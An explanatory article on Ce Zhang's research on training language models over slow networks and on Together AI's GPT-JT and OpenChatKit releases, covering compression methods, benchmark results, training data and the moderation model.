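# Ce Zhang and Together's GPT-JT and OpenChatKit releases

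## Ce Zhang's research on slow networks and the founding of Together

Ce Zhang is a computer scientist who designs systems for training machine-learning models. In 2022 he co-founded the start-up Together, now called Together AI, and became its chief technology officer. The company released GPT-JT, a language model with 6 billion parameters, in November 2022, and OpenChatKit, a kit for building chatbots, in March 2023. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Developers normally train such models inside one data center, where very fast cables connect the graphics processors (GPUs). Much of Zhang's research concerns decentralized training, or training one model on machines joined by ordinary, slow network links. Together trained GPT-JT this way.

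### From ETH Zurich to Together

Zhang studied at Peking University, took his doctorate at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and spent another year at Stanford, according to his speaker biography at DistributedML, a workshop he helped organize. Christopher Ré advised him at both American universities. Zhang was a professor at ETH Zurich when he co-founded Together in June 2022 with Ré and Percy Liang, both Stanford professors, and Vipul Ved Prakash, the chief executive. Prakash had earlier written a collaborative spam filter, built the company Cloudmark around it and worked on deep learning at Apple.

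In early 2024, Zhang and Prakash described the founding on the Latent Space podcast episode *Cloud Intelligence at the speed of 5000 tok/s*. Prakash said he and Ré had been discussing how to make models cheaper to build. They thought the capital needed was a great barrier but data was not, since models learn from a subset of the web. Ré introduced him to Zhang, and within about five minutes Prakash had decided that they were starting a company. Its early focus was on "GPUs around the internet", or whether they could build models on scattered, cheaper processors. That depended on reducing the traffic between machines, which Prakash said Zhang had worked on for a decade.

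Zhang, who talked less about the market, said he and Ré had worked together for about ten years, through several generations of models. Their optimization work was "always about data movement", whether between machines or between the memories inside one machine. With the new wave of models, he thought it was the right time to turn that research into something real.

These are recollections, and by 2024 Together was running some 7,000 to 8,000 GPUs, mostly recent data-center models. But papers from 2022 support the recollections. Ré, Liang and Zhang co-wrote one about training on GPUs scattered around the world, and Together supplied the computing. Prakash also had a political reason. In *Together's $20M seed funding to build open-source AI and cloud platform*, which announced the company's first large investment, Prakash (2023) explained that the founders saw the price of GPU clusters concentrating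 the new models in a few corporations.

### Why training needs fast networks

At each training step, the model processes a batch of text, and a calculation that runs backward through its layers produces the gradient, a list with one correction for each parameter. The computer applies the corrections and moves on to the next batch. Training a large model on one machine would take far too long, so developers divide the work among several machines, and there are two common ways to do this.

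In data parallelism, each group of machines holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the data. The groups then average their gradients to keep the copies identical. A gradient is as large as the model. At the usual 16 bits per number, a model with 1.3 billion parameters takes up 2.6 gigabytes and GPT-3, with 175 billion, takes up 350 gigabytes, according to figures from a talk by Zhang's co-author Binhang Yuan (Yuan (2023), in *Accommodating LLM Training over Decentralized Computational Resources*). Sending 2.6 gigabytes takes a fifth of a second at 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), a data-center speed, but 21 seconds at 1 Gbps, and the machines may have to do this at every step.

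Pipeline parallelism is for models too large for one GPU. Engineers split the model's layers among several machines. Each machine sends its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers produce, to the next machine. Each machine then returns the gradients of those activations to the previous one, which uses them to calculate its own corrections. These messages are smaller than a full gradient, about 24 megabytes per thousand tokens (word fragments) for GPT-3. But a batch can contain a few million tokens, and machines sit idle while they wait for data.

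Large runs combine both methods and generate the traffic of both. For a model with 6.7 billion parameters on 32 machines, Yuan estimated that each machine would send and receive 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) over the run. The computing would take about 200 hours. Communication would take 93 hours at 100 Gbps and 930 hours at 10 Gbps. By the same arithmetic, it would take 9,300 hours at 1 Gbps, or more than a year.

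Zhang had been working on this problem since well before Together. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, compared two ways of keeping copies of a model in step. In the usual, centralized method, every machine reports to a central server, which becomes a bottleneck as machines join. The method the paper calls decentralized has no central server, and each machine averages its parameters only with its neighbors'. In a ring, for instance, the load on each machine stays constant as the ring grows. Researchers had treated the decentralized method as a compromise for networks where the centralized one was not possible. Lian and colleagues proved that the two need about the same total computation if training runs for long enough, though the length their proof requires grows steeply with the number of machines. In experiments with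 up to 112 GPUs, the decentralized method was up to ten times faster when bandwidth was low or delays were long. Both methods used data parallelism, so they assumed a model small enough to fit on each machine.

### Choosing which machines talk to each other

Zhang and his colleagues presented two papers on larger models at the NeurIPS conference in late 2022. In one of them, *Decentralized Training of Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Environments*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2022) left the messages unchanged and looked for the best machines to exchange them. They pictured the work as a grid with one GPU in each cell, a row for each copy of the model and a column for each stage of the pipeline. With 64 GPUs, the grid might be eight by eight. GPUs in the same column hold the same layers and exchange gradients. Neighbors in a row exchange activations.

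Which GPU goes in which cell matters a great deal, because links differ in speed and distance doesn't reliably predict how fast they are. The researchers measured 1.05 Gbps between Amazon's data centers in Ohio and London, but only 0.36 Gbps between Virginia and London, although Virginia is closer. They therefore needed a way to score an arrangement without running it. Their two-level cost model estimates the time for a message as the link's delay plus the message's size divided by the link's bandwidth.

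The upper level covers the gradients and divides the GPUs into equal groups, one for each stage. Within each group, every GPU exchanges pieces of the gradient with every other. All the groups do this at the same time, so the exchange takes as long as the slowest GPU in the slowest group. The lower level links these groups into pipelines. It pairs the members of any two groups so that the slowest pair is as fast as possible, then looks for the fastest order in which to visit every group once. This is the traveling salesman problem without the return to the start. An arrangement's score is the sum of the times for the two levels.

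There are too many possible arrangements to check them all, so the program uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a pool of candidate groupings, combines two of them, improves the result by swapping GPUs between groups, and replaces the worst candidate if the new one is better. A fast link inside a group is wasted because the group has to wait for its slowest link anyway, so the swaps move one of the two linked GPUs to another group, which lets the link carry pipeline traffic instead. The training software also sends, receives and computes at the same time, which hides part of the remaining delay.

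The test model had the design of GPT-3 but 1.3 billion parameters, and the researchers also varied its number of layers. They trained it on 64 Nvidia V100 GPUs in five settings:

| Setting | Links between machines |
|---|---|
| Data center, standard rental | 25 Gbps |
| Data center, cheaper "spot" machines | 10 Gbps |
| Two data centers, Ohio and Virginia | 10 Gbps within each; 1.12 Gbps and 10 ms delay between them |
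| Four US regions | 2 Gbps within a region; 1.0–1.3 Gbps and 10–70 ms between regions |
| Eight regions worldwide | 2 Gbps within a region; 0.3–1.3 Gbps and 10–250 ms between regions |

In the worldwide setting, the system ran 4.8 times faster than Megatron and 3.6 times faster than DeepSpeed, the leading training programs of the time. In the other settings, it was 1.2 to 2.5 times faster. Training was up to 2.7 times faster with the scheduler than with GPUs placed at random.

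The comparison with a data center was the most important figure for Together's plans, and the paper gives two versions of it. In one passage, the worldwide system is 1.7 to 2.3 times slower than Megatron and DeepSpeed in the standard data center. In the introduction and the detailed results, it is 1.7 to 3.5 times slower. Together AI's *NeurIPS 2022* (2022), an unsigned company post, used the narrower range, while Yuan used the wider one in his 2023 talk. The wider range is safer to quote. Both ranges come with the remark that the network was up to 100 times slower, but going by the bandwidths in the table, the links between machines were roughly 20 to 80 times slower.

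The researchers simulated the slow links in these tests by measuring real connections between Amazon's regions and imposing the same delays and bandwidths on their 64 GPUs. An appendix reports one run over a real long-distance link, using 32 rented GPUs at two sites in the United States, where models of up to 13 billion parameters ran at 26 to 30 percent of the hardware's peak speed. But that link carried almost 4 Gbps, several times more than the worldwide links. Yuan and colleagues also assumed that every GPU was of the same type and never failed or dropped out, and they measured speed without training any model to completion. Together AI acknowledged in its post that fault tolerance, security and much larger models still needed work.

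### Sending changes instead of activations

The other NeurIPS paper describes a way to make the messages smaller. Communication compression, which means sending fewer or coarser numbers, was already common for gradients in data parallelism, but activations are harder to compress. If a machine rounds 1 at random to either 0 or 2, the result is still correct on average. But if the next layer squares its input, it produces 0 or 4, which averages 2 instead of 1. Neural network layers are also nonlinear, so rounding errors that cancel out in the activations do not cancel out in the gradient, and training drifts in a wrong direction.

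Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2022) got around this with AQ-SGD, a method they introduced in *Fine-tuning Language Models over Slow Networks using Activation Quantization with Guarantees*. They designed it for fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on new data and usually goes through the same examples several times. On the first pass, a machine sends its activations for each example in full, and both sender and receiver keep a copy. On later passes, the sender subtracts the stored activations from the new ones and sends only the difference, rounded to a few bits, which both machines add to their copies.

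The benefit grows during training. As the model converges, it changes less between passes, so the differences shrink. The same few bits then cover a narrower range, which reduces the rounding error and helps the model converge further. Wang and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, the method converges at the same rate as ordinary training, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. For the simple rounding scheme they analyze, the proof requires 6 to 16 bits per number, depending on how many numbers a message holds, but 2 to 4 bits were often enough in their experiments.

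Those experiments fine-tuned two models with 1.5 billion parameters, DeBERTa and GPT-2, on four datasets, with each model split across eight machines. Rounding the activations directly gave worse models and sometimes made training break down. AQ-SGD needed only slightly more steps than training without compression. On slow networks it reached the same quality up to 4.3 times faster, and up to 4.9 times faster when the researchers also compressed the gradients sent between copies of the model. With GPT-2, cutting the bandwidth from 10 Gbps to 0.1 Gbps slowed uncompressed training from 3.8 sequences of text per second to 0.5, but slowed training with AQ-SGD only from 4.0 to 3.4.

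The researchers again simulated the slow network by throttling the bandwidth between machines in Amazon's cloud. They describe no added delay like the 250 milliseconds in the scheduling tests, so the 1.18 figure probably makes the method look faster than it would be between machines on different continents. AQ-SGD must also store the old activations, which take up roughly a terabyte in total for the GPT-2 model. It offers little benefit for training a model from scratch on data it sees only once, because it sends the activations uncompressed on the first pass.

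### Zhang's stated purpose

Zhang made the case for this research in January 2023, in the abstract of a Stanford talk that Fu (2023) sent to the seminar's mailing list in *MLSys Seminar Episode 68*. He wrote that developers train large models mostly in data centers because training algorithms communicate so heavily, and that this dependence on fast connections is "becoming the limiting factor of further scaling". He meant this to include data centers as well as spot machines and volunteers' computers. Yuan later explained that to grow tenfold, a data center has to connect ten times as many machines at full speed. Zhang's abstract, written two months after GPT-JT came out, also mentioned a "current effort" to train foundation models (large general-purpose models) in a decentralized way.

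According to the biography published with the abstract, Zhang's research aims to make machine learning affordable, trustworthy and widely accessible. On his homepage, he writes that he wants "to democratize machine learning for everyone". The scheduling paper, which he co-wrote, connects this aim to slow networks. Yuan and colleagues argued that if developers could use cheaper and more scattered hardware, training would cost less, and smaller research groups and companies could afford foundation models. They added that cheap computing outside anyone's control could also accelerate the risks of such models, and they called for new forms of governance.

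Neither NeurIPS paper measured the financial cost of a decentralized run. A system that runs 1.7 to 3.5 times slower saves money only if each GPU-hour is cheaper by more than that factor. Yuan and colleagues cited an estimate that electricity and cooling for a volunteer's GPU cost 50 to 100 times less than renting a comparable one at Amazon's spot prices. That saving would far outweigh the slowdown, but the estimate applies to hardware that somebody has already bought and is willing to lend.

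## GPT-JT: a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned over slow links

Together launched GPT-JT on November 29, 2022, with an unsigned post titled *Releasing GPT-JT powered by open-source AI*. The company claimed that the model classified text better than most models with over 100 billion parameters, and that it had trained the model over links of at most 1 Gbps. The first claim depends mostly on the training data and the second on a method for reducing traffic between machines, so either could be true without the other.

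### The base model and the data

Together made GPT-JT by fine-tuning GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research collective EleutherAI, on 3.53 billion tokens. GPT-3 has 29 times as many parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 2,500 times as much computing as this fine-tuning.

The first 2.62 billion tokens came from the Pile, EleutherAI's large text collection. Together used them with UL2, a training objective (the task a model is trained on) from Google Research. GPT-J had learned to predict each token using only the tokens before it. Together relaxed this rule for the opening of each text, which serves as a prompt, according to the model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Every token in the prompt can draw on every other, including later ones, while the old rule still applies to the rest of the text, which the model has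 to predict. In a five-token text with a three-token prompt, for example, the first token can draw on all three prompt tokens instead of only itself, and the fourth and fifth are handled as before.

This suits classification, where the whole text is available before the model answers. The developers offered that reasoning as an intuition and did not report testing UL2 by itself.

The remaining 0.92 billion tokens mixed ordinary text with solved tasks:

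| Source | Share | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 55% | 506 million | General text |
| Public Pool of Prompts (P3) | 20% | 184 million | English datasets covering 55 tasks, reworded as prompts |
| Natural Instructions | 20% | 184 million | Over 1,600 tasks, each with a plain-language definition |
| Chain-of-thought data | 5% | 46 million | Questions with the reasoning written out before the answer |

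Solved tasks therefore made up about 12 percent of the whole run. According to one of the developers in the discussion thread *PrefixLM finetuning details*, the software packed several examples into a sequence of 2,048 tokens, then cut it at a random point into a prompt and a target. The prompt contained no solved examples if the cut came early, and a few for the model to imitate if it came later. For Natural Instructions, all the examples in a sequence came from one dataset. That format looks a lot like the test Together later used, in which a model sees a few labeled texts and has to label the next one.

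### From 633 terabytes to 12.7

Together trained four copies of the model in parallel. Each copy processed 16 sequences per step, which makes 131,072 tokens per step for all four and about 27,000 steps for the run. With ordinary data parallelism, Together calculated, each machine would have had to communicate 633 terabytes. That comes to 23.5 gigabytes per step, close to twice the 12.2 gigabytes that the model's weights take up, as one would expect if a machine sends a full gradient and gets the average back. At 1 Gbps the time is

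633 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 5.1 million seconds ≈ 1,400 hours.

Together says that communication alone would have taken 1,440 hours, or sixty days, without its method. With the method, each machine communicated 12.7 terabytes, about 50 times less, which takes 28 hours. The average communication time per step fell from a little over three minutes to under four seconds.

The company explained only briefly how it did this. It used an optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into changes to the model) based on the team's earlier research, along with "local training which randomly skips global communications". In local training, each worker (a machine or group of machines) updates its own copy of the model for a while without communicating with the others. The copies drift apart until the workers next average them. Together credited two papers from 2022 as its inspiration.

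Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) tested the extreme case of local training in *lo-fi*, where workers never communicated during fine-tuning and averaged their models once, at the end. In the main experiment, four machines with eight GPUs each fine-tuned an image classifier. The averaged model labeled 86.00 percent of test images correctly, compared with 85.96 percent when the machines exchanged gradients at every step and 85.66 percent for a single machine's model before averaging.

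Averaging two good models trained from scratch usually produces a bad one. Models fine-tuned from the same starting point, however, seem to stay in one region where the error is low everywhere, so their average is good too. GPT-JT's workers had this advantage because they all started from GPT-J. But the language models in *lo-fi* had at most 1.3 billion parameters, and Wortsman and colleagues called those experiments preliminary. They also found that using more than four machines to train the image classifier didn't further improve its accuracy on the main test.

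The random skipping resembles *ProxSkip* (Mishchenko, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2022), a method for machines that hold different data. After each local step, a weighted coin flip determines whether the machines average their models. Without a correction, skipping most of the averaging would let the copies drift apart, because each machine's data pulls its copy toward a different solution. Even if all the copies reached the best joint solution, the next local step would move them off it. Each machine therefore keeps a running estimate of its own pull and subtracts it from the gradient.

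Mishchenko and colleagues proved how much communication this saves. The difficulty of a training problem depends on its condition number, κ, which measures how unevenly the error curves in different directions. The number of averaging rounds grows in proportion to κ in ordinary gradient descent, but only to the square root of κ in ProxSkip, which takes about the same number of training steps. If κ is 10,000, the machines need to average only about once every 100 steps. The proof covers strongly convex problems, in which the error surface is a bowl with one lowest point. A language model's error surface does not have this shape, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-JT. Together's post also does not mention the correction term.

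### CocktailSGD

The method was later called "Cocktail SGD", which Yuan listed in his June 2023 talk as the one used for GPT-JT. It combines three ways of sending less data, each insufficient alone. Rounding can shrink a 16-bit number at most 16 times, to a single bit. Sending a random selection of parameters can shrink the message by any amount, but it leaves out many of the largest changes. Top-K selection keeps the largest changes, but the sender must also send information identifying which ones it selected.

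CocktailSGD applies them in sequence. Suppose that a model has a million parameters, that the random draw and the top-K selection each keep one number in five, and that rounding leaves 4 of the 16 bits:

| Step | Numbers kept | Bits to send |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Draw one in five at random | 200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Keep the largest fifth of those | 40,000 | 640,000 |
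| Round each to 4 bits | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The nominal compression is 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 times. The random draw adds almost nothing to the message, because sender and receiver can generate the same draw from a shared seed. The top-K choice must be sent, most simply as one bit for each of the 200,000 drawn parameters, marking it as kept or dropped. This brings the message to 360,000 bits and reduces the actual compression to about 44 times. The example settings in the published code for *CocktailSGD* are 10 percent, 20 percent and 4 bits, which give a nominal compression of 200 times, or about 89 times with the same marking included.

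A worker keeps any change it doesn't send in its own copy. The next time the draw includes that parameter, the whole change since the last exchange is eligible to be sent. The messages also travel while the GPUs compute the next step, so the averages arrive one step late. A message causes no delay as long as it takes no longer than the computing.

*Qsparse-local-SGD* (2019) had already combined selection, rounding and local steps, and sent 15 to 20 times fewer bits than the best earlier methods when training an image classifier. *CocktailSGD* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, ICML 2023), with Zhang as last author, applied the approach to large language models. It reported up to 117 times compression when fine-tuning models of up to 20 billion parameters, with no harm to convergence. Training at 500 megabits per second, half GPT-JT's bandwidth, was about 1.2 times slower than in a data center.

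Top-K selection has a drawback for larger models. In standard averaging, machines pass partial sums to each other, which works only if they all send the same parameters. With top-K, each machine picks its own, so the system needs a central server to collect the changes and has to compress twice. *DiLoCoX* (2025), a later paper on decentralized training that targeted a 100-billion-parameter model, rejected top-K for this reason.

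GPT-JT probably used an early version of CocktailSGD, so the CocktailSGD paper's best figures should not be credited to the GPT-JT run. Yuan's slides label the random draw "local training", the same term as in the launch post. On this reading, workers skip most parameters at each exchange, whereas in ProxSkip they skip whole exchanges. Both methods average a given parameter only occasionally. The launch post doesn't mention top-K selection or rounding, though the optimizer from "previous work" could have included them, since the team had already compressed gradients in its AQ-SGD experiments. GPT-JT's compression of about 50 times is also well below the paper's 117.

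### Second place on RAFT

Together's main test was RAFT, a set of 11 text-classification tasks chosen to resemble work that people would pay for. Each task comes with only 50 labeled examples. *RAFT* (2021) explains that this is about as many as people are willing to label by hand. GPT-3 averaged 0.627 out of 1 on the benchmark, and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo averaged 0.481.

To compare the models, Together followed HELM, Stanford's standard procedure for testing language models on many tasks. GPT-JT improved considerably on GPT-J and came second, just behind OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT davinci v2. BLOOM, an open model similar in size to InstructGPT, ranked in the lower half, as The Decoder pointed out in *GPT-JT is an open source GPT-3 alternative with a decentralized approach*.

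That is an impressive rank for a model of this size, but it depends on which other models were included. First-place InstructGPT had been trained to follow instructions, but BLOOM had not. Open models with training like GPT-JT's already existed, including Flan-T5 and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM fine-tuned on tasks. Together's *HELM* (2022), published twelve days before GPT-JT, mentioned both as new releases that would add to the benchmark's workload. GPT-JT had beaten larger models that mostly lacked task training, and a fairer comparison with similarly trained open models had yet to be made.

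Together's claim that GPT-JT came close to "state-of-the-art models that are much larger" also needs qualifying. Half a year earlier, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) had reported 75.8 percent on RAFT, above the human baseline of 73.5 percent. Its method, T-Few, fine-tunes a model on the 50 examples for each task, while HELM only puts examples in the model's prompt. The results therefore don't belong in one ranking, but anyone who only wanted the best RAFT score in November 2022 would have chosen T-Few.

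The launch result came from people connected to both GPT-JT and HELM. Percy Liang, a co-founder of Together, is a contact author of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced HELM, and Together had supplied the computing for the benchmark's ten open models. There is no sign that these connections skewed the ranking.

Together also compared GPT-JT with GPT-J on HELM's core scenarios, a broader group of tests, and reported gains on many of them. It marked the tests whose datasets also appear in the training portions of Natural Instructions or P3, and listed the only five without this overlap first. Training on a dataset's training portion doesn't reveal the test answers, but it does teach the format and the labels, so a gain on a marked test is weaker evidence of how the model would do on an unfamiliar task.

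GPT-JT's later results on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, an automated comparison of open models, were uneven. It scored 47 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores 25 percent, and 1 percent on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The MMLU score may be inflated by training data, since the model card lists the chain-of-thought data as a file named "MMLU-COT".

These scores show only that the training method didn't ruin the model. Compression and skipped averaging can save time, but at best they leave the model as good as it would have been with full communication. GPT-JT almost certainly outscored GPT-J because it was trained on the solved tasks, perhaps with help from UL2. Together didn't publish a version trained without the solved tasks or without UL2, or one trained on the same data over a fast network. The closest thing to that last comparison is in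 Yuan's slides, which plot the training loss of GPT-J-6B during instruction tuning with 100-fold CocktailSGD compression and with none. He concluded that the compression techniques "compose well".

### What the run tested, and where

According to Yuan, GPT-JT was trained on four workers with two Nvidia A100 GPUs each. This is a modest amount of hardware, but A100s are data-center processors, unlike the GPUs in the volunteers' gaming PCs often mentioned in discussions of decentralized training. Together wrote in its post about algorithms for "heterogeneous GPU hardware", and Clark (2022), in the newsletter Import AI, took this to mean that GPT-JT itself had been trained on a mix of GPUs, but Yuan lists only one type.

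The slow network seems to have carried only the traffic between the four copies of the model. Each copy's layers were split between GPUs, presumably the two belonging to a single worker. If both were in the same machine, the activations never crossed the slow network, so the run did not test the pipeline methods from the two NeurIPS papers.

Together put the time overhead at under 50 percent at launch, and Yuan later gave a compatible figure of 30 percent, compared with a 100 Gbps data-center network. Neither described a second run on a fast network, so the 30 percent may be an estimate. If it is right, the slower run costs the same as a run on the fast network when its GPU-hours are about 23 percent cheaper.

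It is unknown whether the machines that trained GPT-JT were in different places. Together used what it called the Together Research Computer, which Yuan's slides call the Together Decentralized Cloud, a pool of GPUs from Stanford, ETH Zurich, the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the Open Science Grid and the company Crusoe Cloud. The workers could have been at several of these sites, or side by side with their connection limited to 1 Gbps, much as the researchers had simulated slow networks for the NeurIPS papers. The launch post, the model card and Yuan's slides don't specify which. The published code includes instructions for machines in different locations, but these don't show where this run took place.

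A delay of a quarter of a second, the longest in the worldwide scheduling tests, may not matter much for speed when a message already takes almost four seconds to send. Reliability is a bigger concern, because much of the pool consisted of idle university GPUs, which their owners could reclaim at any moment. For the HELM tests, Together had built software that saved its progress and detected when a machine dropped out. But testing a finished model divides easily into independent pieces, whereas training workers depend on each other's updates. Together did not report whether or how often GPT-JT's workers dropped out, and in that same November post it still listed fine-tuning as something it wanted the pool to support.

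### An open recipe

In its launch post, Together called GPT-JT "a first step" and gave more weight to the process behind the model than to the model itself. In that process, people improve community projects a little at a time and then release the results for others to use.

EleutherAI produced GPT-JT's base model and the Pile, Google developed UL2 and the chain-of-thought technique, and large groups of academic and industry researchers produced the solved tasks. Together combined these, trained the model and contributed the method for cutting network traffic. It released the weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone modify and sell the result, and later used them to make its own moderation model for OpenChatKit.

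The day after the launch, Together AI promised to describe its method formally. Together's *CocktailSGD* (2023) did so on April 24, almost five months after the model's release.

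## OpenChatKit: an open chatbot built with LAION and Ontocord

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, the day after Together released GPT-JT. *Announcing OpenChatKit* (2023), an unsigned post by Together, introduced the company's open alternative to ChatGPT on March 10, 2023. Together had made the training data with LAION, a volunteer organization that builds open datasets, and the AI company Ontocord.

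The kit has four parts: a chat model with 20 billion parameters, recipes for fine-tuning it, a retrieval system that looks up information before the model answers, and a moderation model that determines which messages get an answer. Together released the code and both models under the Apache 2.0 license.

### The four parts

The chat model, GPT-NeoXT-Chat-Base-20B, is a fine-tuned version of EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B. A base model like GPT-NeoX-20B only continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Together used OIG-43M, a dataset of about 43 million instructions, to train it to answer. Most of these instructions pair a request with a suitable reply. The model has no memory between messages, so the software puts the earlier conversation before each new message.

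To adapt the model further, a developer puts example conversations in a file and runs a training script. Together suggested building a tutor trained on open textbooks, an assistant for financial questions or a customer support agent. The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the procedure. In a follow-up post on March 30, *OpenChatKit now runs on consumer GPUs with a new 7B parameter model* (2023), Together wrote that the chat model needs 42 gigabytes of GPU memory to run and 640 to fine-tune, as much as eight of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s hold.

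The project's instructions, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, illustrate retrieval with the question "Where is Zurich?" The program first searches an index of Wikipedia, apparently divided into three-sentence passages, for related text. It puts this text before the question and passes both to the chat model as one prompt. The model then answers that Zurich is in Switzerland. The model's parameters don't change, so a developer can update its answers by replacing the index or calling a web search instead.

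The Zurich example is a weak demonstration because a model of this size could probably give the city's location without retrieval. Together hoped better retrieval would reduce false answers, but a later version of the instructions, which also covers Meta's Llama 2, still labels the feature experimental.

The moderation model is a further fine-tuned GPT-JT. It gives each message one of five labels, and only "needs intervention" blocks a reply. The examples here come from its model card, Together's *GPT-JT-Moderation-6B v1*:

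| Label | Example message | Does the chatbot reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | "I want to call in sick" | Yes |
| Possibly needs caution | "I hate my job and I don't want to go there" | Yes |
| Probably needs caution | None given | Yes |
| Needs caution | A remark linking someone to Stormfront, a white supremacist forum | Yes |
| Needs intervention | A claim that "they" do terrible things, so "we should do something about these people" | No |

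The software shows the model the list of labels, a few labeled examples and the new message, and the model fills in the missing label. GPT-JT had done well on tasks of this form in the RAFT tests. Together warned that the moderation model would produce both false positives and false negatives, but the card gives no error rate.

In its launch post, Together says the model checks the user's message, but in the card it says the model also checks the chatbot's answer. Checking the answer matters when a harmless-looking question leads to a harmful reply.

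### How OIG-43M was made

Most of OIG-43M is existing data in a new form. *The OIG Dataset* (Nguyen, Suri and colleagues, 2023) lists 30 component datasets, which contributors made by reworking many different sources into dialogue style. For example, they turned poems into song lyrics and web pages into exercises in filling in missing words, similar to the UL2 objective used for GPT-JT. About three quarters of the dataset is academic collections such as P3 and Natural Instructions, which Together had also used for GPT-JT. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledged that answers in this part may be short and the tasks artificial. The rest includes how-to instructions, essays, stories, school math and basic Python code.

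For one component of the training data, the contributors used Google's UL2 model and Chip, an earlier instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX-20B, to write questions and answers. They then used automatic checks to remove poor or inaccurate ones. The new chatbot has the same base model as Chip, and its training data included any of Chip's mistakes that the checks missed.

LAION was also running Open Assistant, a project to reproduce ChatGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. With OIG, Nguyen and colleagues tested a cheaper approach. They hypothesized that a developer could skip RLHF by fine-tuning first on a huge dataset of average quality, then on a small, high-quality one, which in their case had about 200,000 examples. Together described only the first step in its launch post, but OIG-43M already seems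 to contain the small set, so the release was not a clean test of the hypothesis.

Together advertised OIG as "43 million high-quality instructions", but Nguyen and colleagues called it an "average quality" dataset and still planned to remove duplicates, uninformative instructions and personal information from web pages.

They were also testing a filter for false or contradictory text. It hides a word in a sentence and has a second model fill the gap. If the new word differs, a third model checks whether the two versions contradict each other, and the program converts the result into a score between −1 and 1. In a sentence about a dog barking at a fluffy black cat, the second model replaced "fluffy" with "small". The sentence scored 0.92 because the two descriptions are compatible. When the barking animal was a llama, the model replaced "llama" with "dog", and the score was −0.93. The filter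 catches unlikely statements, but it can miss plausible false ones and reject true ones that are surprising. At launch, only a small sample of filtered data was available.

The Apache license covered only the parts of the dataset that LAION's volunteers had written themselves. Wikipedia text kept its own license, and Nguyen and colleagues relied on fair use for material from the web.

### Who did what

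Together credited LAION's volunteers with creating, curating and cleaning OIG-43M. Nguyen and colleagues credited Together with contributing to many of the component datasets. Ontocord's founders wrote part of the code for reworking the data, and the company led work on OIG-moderation, the dataset used to train the moderation model.

Both posts include Ce Zhang in a list of LAION's volunteers, most of them identified by username, but don't specify what he did. An account called "zhangce" made 4 of the 115 changes to OpenChatKit's code repository, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*. The same account edited the chat model's Hugging Face page twice, to update the description and the link to LAION's post, according to Together's *Commit History*. These records leave out advice, supervision and work on the data, so they are weak evidence of how much Zhang shaped the project. His clearest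 contribution is the earlier research on training over slow networks.

OIG-moderation combined public datasets with material from volunteers. Its sources included people's attempts to provoke Anthropic's models into harmful answers, toxic comments rewritten as instructions, and synthetic messages about depression. The first version had about 66,000 examples and the second 134,000, according to LAION's *Open Instruction Generalist*.

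Ontocord and its partners wanted chatbot operators to set their own rules. A model trained on the data might recognize hate, sexual content or attempts to extract personal information, and each operator would choose what to block. The partners also wanted rules to vary by place and by user, such as through parental controls. Together's moderation model fell short of this. Its five labels rate how worrying a message is without identifying the type of problem, so an operator could make the filter stricter or looser but could not use the labels to allow sexual content while blocking requests for personal information.

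### What outsiders contributed

Anyone could propose a dataset by adding a short file with its web address and description to a GitHub repository. Together would then download the data, process it and include it in the next training run. It was easier to give feedback through the online demo, where visitors could rate an answer, flag it as inappropriate or follow a link to write a better one.

In less than three weeks, the demo handled over 240,000 requests and received more than 1,200 feedback submissions. People also downloaded the models over 18,000 times. Together published the feedback as a dataset and used it to fine-tune an updated chat model and a new one with 7 billion parameters, small enough for many consumer GPUs.

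It is less clear how much the feedback improved the models. Together reported that three example emails had made them "considerably better" at writing emails, and printed three pairs of answers from before and after. The new dinner invitation invites people to dinner, which the old one did not. But another prompt asks for a letter of resignation, and both answers negotiate a salary instead. The heading above it mentions a raise, so Together may have printed the wrong prompt. If the prompt is right, the model failed the task both before and after the feedback. Together published no measured comparison on a larger set of emails.

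There is less evidence that outsiders contributed datasets. In late 2024, OpenDataHub, the repository for contributed data, had 124 stars (users' bookmarks) and 30 copies on GitHub. Those figures show some interest, but they don't show how many datasets Together accepted.

The code repository attracted much more attention, with about 9,000 stars and 1,000 copies. By March 2026, 62 people had reported 76 issues, and 19 people had proposed 40 changes, 23 of which the project accepted. But only 18 accounts had made the repository's 115 changes, and some of those accounts belonged to Together's staff. The last update came in April 2024.

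### Training over slow links

Together fine-tuned the chat model over 1 Gbps links with data parallelism and "aggressive communication compression". The run sent 1.95 terabytes of data, compared with 172 terabytes at the usual 16 bits per number. At 1 Gbps, that reduces the time spent on communication from about 16 days to a little over four hours:

172 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 1.38 million seconds ≈ 382 hours

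1.95 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second ≈ 15,600 seconds ≈ 4.3 hours

The reduction is about 88 times, compared with 50 for GPT-JT. The example settings in the published CocktailSGD code imply a reduction of 89 times, so Together may have used those settings here.

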